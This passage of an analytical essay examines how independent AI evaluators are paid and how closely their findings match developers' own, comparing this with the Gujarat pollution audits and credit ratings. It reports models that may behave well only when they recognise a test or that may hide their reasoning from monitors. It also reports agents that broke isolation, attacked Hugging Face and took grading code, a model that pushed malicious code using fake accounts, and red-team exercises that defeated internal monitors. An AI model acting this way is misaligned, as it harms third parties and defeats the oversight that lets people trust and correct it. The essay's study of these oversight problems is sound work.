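| November 2026: automated research, July's models | Low risk, research not yet twice as fast | Agreed on risk, but thought the models might have crossed a threshold | Private report, internal data, staff interviews | Wording, and whether the threshold had been crossed |

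The agreement in October 2025 came after two months of revision. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appeared. The two published documents show the close agreement between the developer and METR after these revisions. The earlier draft is better evidence of how sound the developer's case was before anyone checked it.

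One of the corrections concerned a factual claim about training. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide that reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When the evaluators asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This check did not depend on anyone suspecting dishonesty, because the claim was on a list of assumptions that METR had asked Anthropic to confirm.

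METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one of these interviews by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model.

The error that the May 2026 review found was smaller, but it favoured the company. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It reported that none thought the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 had at first given answers suggesting it might. Anthropic contacted those five, and four then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered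 the question directly, but METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

Correcting the count changes the result only from 16 out of 16 to 15 out of 16. Following up only the worrying answers matters more, because some employees who gave reassuring answers may have misread the question too, and one-sided checking can only make the model look less capable. Lilienfeld and Jones described the same practice in psychological testing. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

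The survey would have been weak evidence even with a perfect count. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic would still have counted them as ruling it out. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests, and months of public use, had given no sign that the model could automate research. In March, too, METR was more confident because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But a developer doesn't have evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model, and never gets it for a model that only its staff use.

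The most persistent disagreement is over whether models behave well in tests because they recognise them as tests. In 2025 METR argued that Opus 4 might do this without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In March 2026 METR's main disagreement was again about how much Anthropic's behavioural tests could reveal, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had also raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR's objections may have contributed to these changes, but the models had also become more capable.

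Three METR staff reviewed that part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. After Anthropic commented on a draft, they made small changes but did not change their conclusions. A review like this can show whether an argument is coherent, but it is much less likely to catch an error like the one about training pressure, which came to light only because METR asked for more than the report contained.

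### Whether AI had doubled the speed of progress

In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research, but didn't say how close to doubling it thought the speed-up was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

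The public wording, "significantly faster" but "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate for a figure of 1.97. But it would also describe a figure of 1.4, and the difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on a doubling. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The two organisations had the same numbers, so this was a disagreement about wording, and only someone with access to the private report could have noticed it.

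In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models had been low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is serious.

Anthropic had meanwhile given METR much greater access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators spent eleven weeks with internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. Most of them concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed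 most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The public part of the case depends mainly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

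Even a figure of exactly 2 wouldn't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because METR compared current progress with the average over an earlier period, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the index rose by an average of 15 points a year in the earlier period but by 18 a year in its best sustained stretch, a current rate of 30 would be twice the average but only 1.67 times the best stretch. Brinsa reports a related concern that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

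Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing research, not from more computing power or other resources. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. That would be enough if AI must account for most of the doubling, but not if it must account for all of it.

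Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a share filing the same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By November, the remaining disagreement was whether the company was just short of the threshold or just past it.

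Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration. The findings therefore seem to have surprised the evaluators, which makes it less likely that they read the evidence as alarming because they expected it to be.

Employees' impressions would have given a much higher figure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. Suppose an experiment used to take two days to set up and two to run. If the setup becomes 12 times as fast, the whole experiment takes about 2.2 days instead of 4, which is less than twice as fast.

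Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that even if staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, and it calls a fourfold speed-up at Anthropic very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who was readier to believe in large gains, noted that Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 and calculated that AI had more than doubled their research output. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagreed, and an outside evaluator's published verdict, like a company's, can leave out such differences of opinion.

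### Incidents and monitoring

A developer may find its own mistakes while preparing records for an outsider. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

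Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, when they agreed that the model's sabotage risk was very low. Knowing about it might not have changed their minds, because Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. But METR had warned in March that Opus 4.6 might have misbehaved in ways nobody had yet detected. When a developer and an outside evaluator rely on the same incomplete records, they can reach the same wrong conclusion.

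OpenAI had a larger incident that July, which it called a "warning shot", when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), added that five agents had also reached its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

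These accounts mostly cover different parts of the incident, so it is hard to say whether they agree. METR's conclusion about motive is the least certain part because it requires interpreting what agents wrote and did. It matters in practice because better protection for the answers wouldn't stop agents that want to know how they are being graded. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the incident at a Senate hearing in September. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he told senators that they needed facts about what AI systems had done.

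In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute was both the evaluator and an interested party. During one of its tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and run the model without its usual safeguards against hacking. It reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic had built the model and the institute had designed the test, so each had a reason to emphasise the other's part in what happened.

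Anthropic and the institute agreed on the main facts in their separate October reports. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because these models more often recognised when they were being tested.

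The same results can support either view. Suppose, as an invented example, that the older model attacks in 50 of 100 runs and the newer one in 20. If the newer model mentions being tested in 60 runs and never attacks in those, it attacks in 20 of the other 40. That 50% rate matches the older model's, so recognising tests could explain the whole improvement. If the newer model instead attacked equally often whether or not it mentioned a test, better training would be the more likely explanation. This comparison would still miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it, which was METR's concern about Opus 4.

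METR has also tested the systems that companies use to watch their own agents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI start operating without the company's permission. All four companies took part in the same pilot over the same month, which should make their results easier to compare than those of separate reviews. In an exercise at Anthropic, a METR researcher played a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) concluded that current models would find this very hard, because a monitor that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

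METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI, which uncovered several ways for agents to avoid monitoring. When the exercise began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards). It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. This change, like the correction about training pressure, came after an outsider asked about the issue.

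### Outsiders who were less alarmed

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped, putting it about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. Because the review used only public evidence, Anthropic may have had better evidence that the model had improved at finding them.

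Outside researchers have also found less effect than developers when studying whether AI helps beginners with biology. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model averaged 63% on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, while people with only the internet averaged 25%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 beginners in a real laboratory. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether people completed a core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

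The trials measured different things, so both results can be right. A model may help someone write a good plan without giving them the practical skill to carry it out, which would support the assumption about tacit knowledge that Brent and McKelvey criticised. But so few people finished the tasks that the laboratory trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their result is good evidence against a very large effect for models from mid-2025, but we can infer little from it about models released since.

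A developer and an outside evaluator can report very different scores for what seems to be the same model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult math questions. OpenAI's chart also included a lower score for the model with less computing power. When Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025, it scored about 10%, close to that lower score. OpenAI had given the model more computing power for the headline result, the public version wasn't identical to the one announced, and Epoch AI had used a newer set of problems. These differences could explain the gap without anyone having made up a result, but the headline score was still higher than customers should have expected.

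The direction of this gap is consistent with commercial interest, since OpenAI was advertising mathematical ability. It is also consistent with more accurate measurement, since OpenAI knew how to get the most out of its own model. This case can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a test of a dangerous ability might.

### Why there is no combined estimate for AI

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) comes closest to a systematic comparison of developers and outsiders. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 183 evaluations published after release. Developers said little about harms such as bias, and in some areas less over time, while outsiders examined bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. Only developers could give reliable information on matters such as where the training data came from. The paper compares which subjects each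 side covered, so it doesn't measure whether developers report safer results than outsiders when both test the same thing.

Nobody can yet calculate an authorship effect for AI evaluations the way researchers did for violence risk tools, because there are only a handful of cases in which a developer and an outsider evaluated the same model. Even with 104 samples, the 2013 meta-analysis of violence risk tools couldn't rule out other explanations. Suppose there were ten such cases for AI, and the outsider judged the model more dangerous than the developer did in seven. If developers and outsiders were equally likely to give the more worrying verdict, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 34% of the time.

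The pairs aren't independent, either. METR has worked with five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), but its published reviews of developers' own risk reports are mostly of Anthropic's. Four reviews of one company by one evaluator are closer to one case followed over time than to four separate cases. If METR is unusually strict, or Anthropic unusually careful, that would affect the average.

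The pairs also do not share a scale. The violence risk studies all recorded who reoffended, so researchers could convert their results to one measure. The AI cases include a disputed count in a survey, an estimated growth rate, a judgement about agents' motives and several verdicts of "low" or "very low". Anthropic's "very low" may not mean the same probability as METR's. When the two sides run numerical tests, they often use different model versions, tools and amounts of computing power, any of which can change a score by more than the bias researchers want to measure.

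Outsiders also depend on developers for much of their evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's research abilities before release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, a staff interview and scores on 212 tests. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 in a similar way. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. If the developer's scores were too low, the outsider's estimate would probably be too low as well, and the gap between them would be smaller than the developer's actual error.

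Some outside evaluators' tests are also reaching their limits. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and that METR no longer gives precise estimates for models above that level. If an outside evaluator and a developer both use tests that are too easy for a model, they can't learn much by comparing scores.

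The most serious problem with averaging these results is that companies mostly decide which outsiders to admit, and for which models. Suppose an outsider would disagree with 40% of all developers' verdicts. If companies correctly predict which ones, and allow every check that would end in agreement but only a quarter of the rest, outsiders will disagree in about 14% of the cases they see. The companies that let METR in may well be the ones with the least to hide, and nobody knows what an evaluator would have found at the others.

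A useful estimate of developer bias would require a developer and an outsider to test the same version of a model on the same tasks, with equal computing power and without seeing each other's results. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the models, preferably at random from all major releases. If bias made the developer's verdict the more reassuring one in 70% of cases, researchers would have about a 78% chance of detecting it with 50 pairs of evaluations. The outsider could also repeat some tests with the developer's help. If scores for dangerous abilities rose, the outsider's lower scores would be partly due to tests that hadn't fully drawn out the model's abilities.

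## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A company that chooses its own outside evaluator can pick one it expects to be lenient, and an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. There have been too few AI evaluations to measure how much this matters, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured it among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes the experiment, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

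### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 a court began requiring Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

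Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the audits were too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

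The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system, and the rest stayed under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so factories couldn't choose a lenient one. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

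Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, including 73% that were only just within it. The repeat readings put 41% within the limit, including 19% only just within it. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a number within the limit without measuring anything.

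The table shows the share of all air and water readings that were within the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |

Auditors therefore wrongly cleared about 29% of all readings under the old system and about 5% under the new one, which made a favourable report much better evidence of compliance. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, they cleared about 65% of over-limit readings under the old system and about 14% under the new one. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report would then have risen from about 1.5 to about 7.

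Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system, which suggests that the new system didn't simply attract better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very high readings under the old system account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine, because they came from factories with a record of violations.

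The improvement came mainly from reductions in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator's penalties depended on how far a reading exceeded the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad report was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

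The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Two comparisons give some clues, though neither was randomised. Under the new system, the pollution levels that auditors reported fell gradually during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if a college had recently rechecked one of their factories.

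Duflo and colleagues also doubted that the changes would work well separately. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could choose lenient ones even with a central fund, and a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some rechecks. Without rechecks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

They estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including pollution-control equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300. These figures are tentative because they depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

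### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. An agency that works for issuers may know more about them, which could explain a difference in ratings, but it doesn't easily explain why the difference grows with the amount of business at stake.

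Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. One team assigned the ratings and another monitored them. The monitoring team, which was further from the business side, made more accurate judgements, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so an evaluator may be able to reduce commercial pressure on its judgements by separating the staff who make them from the staff who win contracts.

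### How AI evaluators pay for their work

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

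METR relies mostly on donations from foundations and individuals. It accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Some of this use is part of testing, because an evaluator has to run a model to assess it. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to pay for them, and a company could stop supplying them. METR doesn't give the tokens' value in its account of its funding, so outsiders can't judge how much it depends on them.

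Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as donations without conditions. It had received nothing from the companies themselves and, by November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations. Its policy allows paid evaluations if it discloses the payment. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers and bars staff from evaluating a company in which they, their spouse or their dependants have a significant financial interest.

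Those donations could bias Transluce in more than one direction. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception. Employees of OpenAI's main rival gave Transluce five times as much in 2025 as OpenAI's own employees did. If donors influenced Transluce's findings, they might make them too harsh on OpenAI. The disclosed figures also count only donors employed by a developer when they gave, so they would miss a former employee who still owned stock in the company.

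Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants and investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. These rules prevent a developer from paying more for a good result, but not from hiring a different evaluator after a bad one, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

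Apollo Research has also done research with OpenAI, including tests of training meant to prevent models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers' aims. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo Research staff would spend four months at OpenAI. One of their tasks is to find out whether training encourages models to undermine the company's control. Their earlier work should help them notice faults that a newcomer would miss. It may also make them less willing to conclude that a method they helped to study doesn't work, as with designers who test their own risk tools.

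Accenture has closer commercial ties to the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the evaluations and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. If it found something alarming about Claude, it could lose future work from Anthropic and be embarrassed in front of any client it had advised to use the model.

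Accenture's size gives it some protection, since it has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small evaluator could. But Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, might depend on the contract much more than Accenture does. Griffin and Tang's results suggest it would help to keep Faculty's evaluators separate from the people at Accenture who sell AI services.

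Anthropic agrees that direct payment isn't ideal. When it announced the partnership, it said that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet.

### The criticism of shared donors and social ties

METR still faces criticism even though it refuses company money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally count as having a conflict of interest, and that the same standard should apply to METR's staff.

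Gyges also notes that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

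*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the argument to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. Many of these evaluators share donors, and people move between the evaluators, the charities that fund them and AI companies. One METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman compares this to investors in oil companies funding a charity that funds the oil companies' environmental evaluators. Some donors may have given away their shares in AI companies, and some former employees may have sold theirs, but Bak-Coleman thinks the public would still have reason to distrust the arrangement.

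METR's own policy includes a sensible test for conflicts of interest, in which staff imagine publishing every detail and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman argues that the shared funding fails this test.

A donor's shares in an AI company probably influence an evaluator less than a direct fee from the company would. Suppose an evaluator receives $10 million a year from a donor who keeps 80% of their wealth in the company's shares. If a critical report lowered the share price by 10%, the donor's wealth would fall by 8%. If the donor gives a fixed share of their wealth each year, the grant would fall by $800,000. An evaluator earning the same $10 million directly from the company could lose all of it if the company didn't hire it again. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a donor would stop giving because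 they disliked a report, which an evaluator might fear more than a fall in the share price.

Personal ties may be harder to manage than money. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. About Christiano, a METR spokesperson replied that he joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer about the board seat itself, but a rule on conflicts would also need to cover positions under discussion. Nothing in Curi's report suggests that this one was under discussion during the investigation.

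AI companies and safety officials told Curi more generally that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at AI companies are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right about the expertise, which may justify accepting some of these ties but doesn't show that the ties are harmless. A community this small also has few people who could check its members' work independently.

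Some critics think evaluators are too close to AI companies, which would make them lenient. Others object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on reducing AI risks. Those links could make evaluators too ready to find danger, since their donors already believe it exists. Both pressures could exist at once, and nobody has measured either.

METR's published reviews are somewhat reassuring, because METR found errors in Anthropic's evidence and criticised the company publicly despite its ties. But there is no comparable set of reviews by an evaluator without such ties, so nobody can tell whether METR has been more lenient than such an evaluator would have been.

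Two of Gyges's other objections would apply even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, so an evaluator that wants to stay has a reason not to offend it. Henry Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI, similarly told Curi that he welcomed companies' voluntary disclosures but that they were "only based on their goodwill".

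### Other ways to pay, and limits on outside interests

The audited party hired its own auditor in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, so little direct evidence supports the proposals for changing this in AI.

One option is a pooled levy. Every developer would pay into a fund regardless of its evaluation results, and someone else would choose and pay the evaluators. Drug companies' fees to the FDA work in a similar way. Finding the money shouldn't be difficult, since the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years averages $200 million a year. Deciding who controls it would be harder. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, so the experiment didn't test a fund that the factories paid for. If AI developers ran their fund together, evaluators would need to please the group instead of a single company.

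Governments could pay instead, and to a small extent they already do. METR has a contract with the European AI Office and support from the UK's AI Security Institute. Governments don't depend on model sales, but they may want their countries' AI companies to succeed, and they can cut an evaluator's funding after an unwelcome report. More public money may be slow to arrive in the United States, where the White House prefers the industry to find ways to police itself, according to Curi.

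Philanthropic funding already exists, and METR's work shows that it can support detailed assessments. Its main weakness is that much of the money for AI safety comes from people who invested in AI companies or became rich from them. Evaluators could at least publish the share of their revenue that comes from such people, as Transluce does. Counting former employees and large shareholders too would help.

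A ban on owning equity has few drawbacks and removes an obvious interest, but it affects only people who own shares. Restrictions on other business go further. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the later Dodd-Frank Act limit the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they assess. A similar rule for AI wouldn't fully cover Accenture, which is also a large customer of Anthropic, unless it restricted what evaluators buy from developers as well as what they sell to them. But a ban that broad would exclude firms that have learned how a model fails by using it every day. Anthropic cites Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as one benefit of their partnership.

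Paying in advance can help too. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, so an issuer that disliked a rating couldn't withhold the fee. But the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

Cooling-off periods can bar someone who has recently left a developer from evaluating it, or bar an evaluator from joining the developer too soon afterwards. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include such periods. Bak-Coleman, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), says the Forum's own standard for evaluators does not, and argues that it overlooks recent jobs and pending offers. Bak-Coleman gives the invented example of an evaluator who is offered a job at four times the salary by the company he is assessing. It would be reasonable to require evaluators to disclose any such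 offer and withdraw from the assessment. A long ban on former employees would have a bigger drawback, because it would exclude some of the few people who know how the company's systems work, though they could still evaluate other companies.

Even an evaluator that owned no shares in the developer, sold it nothing and employed none of its former staff would want to be invited back. Banning those ties can't remove that interest, but assigning evaluators at random might.

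### Random assignment with few evaluators

If someone other than the developer assigns evaluators at random, an evaluator won't get more work by writing a lenient report. Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign, with 42 firms working in the first year, but Anthropic and OpenAI named only six evaluators between them in their autumn announcements.

Random assignment can help even when few evaluators are qualified. Suppose there are five and one is lenient. A company that knows which one is lenient and can choose freely will get it every time, while random assignment reduces the chance to 20%. With only two evaluators, the chance would still fall to 50%.

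The developer must not be able to reject the evaluator it is assigned. If one of five evaluators is lenient and assignment is random, a right to reject one evaluator would raise the developer's chance of getting the lenient one from 20% to 40%, and a right to reject two would raise it to 60%. A developer might also reject evaluators indirectly, for example by setting security requirements that only its preferred evaluator can meet. Whoever assigns the evaluators would therefore also need to set those requirements.

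Specialisation is a more serious problem. A group that tests models' knowledge of biology can't easily take over METR's work on automated research. There may be only one or two qualified evaluators for a particular risk, and fewer once those with conflicts of interest have stepped aside. If only one is left, choosing at random makes no difference. Random selection also wouldn't help if all the qualified evaluators had the same donors and friends, as Bak-Coleman fears.

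Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a new team would have to learn much of the same background. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings, such as financial audits, where the auditor has to learn the client's books. An AI evaluator could have a fixed term of, say, three years that could not be renewed immediately. This would give it time to learn and less reason to please the company. One reason not to make the term much longer is that the evaluator's staff might become friends with the people they assess.

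Rechecks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy, because they require only one other qualified team to repeat a random sample of the evaluator's tests under the same conditions. Rechecks would work best for test scores. A judgement that a model poses "low" risk can't be compared with a true value, and paying evaluators for agreeing with each other could encourage them to guess each other's answers.

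AI evaluators would also need more frequent rechecks than Gujarat's auditors did. With a 20% chance of a recheck at each factory, an auditor who invented readings at ten factories had about an 89% chance of a college rechecking at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that published two misleading reports a year would have only a 36% chance of having at least one rechecked that year. With so few reports, rechecking part of every one would make sense.

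## What the evaluator may see and publish

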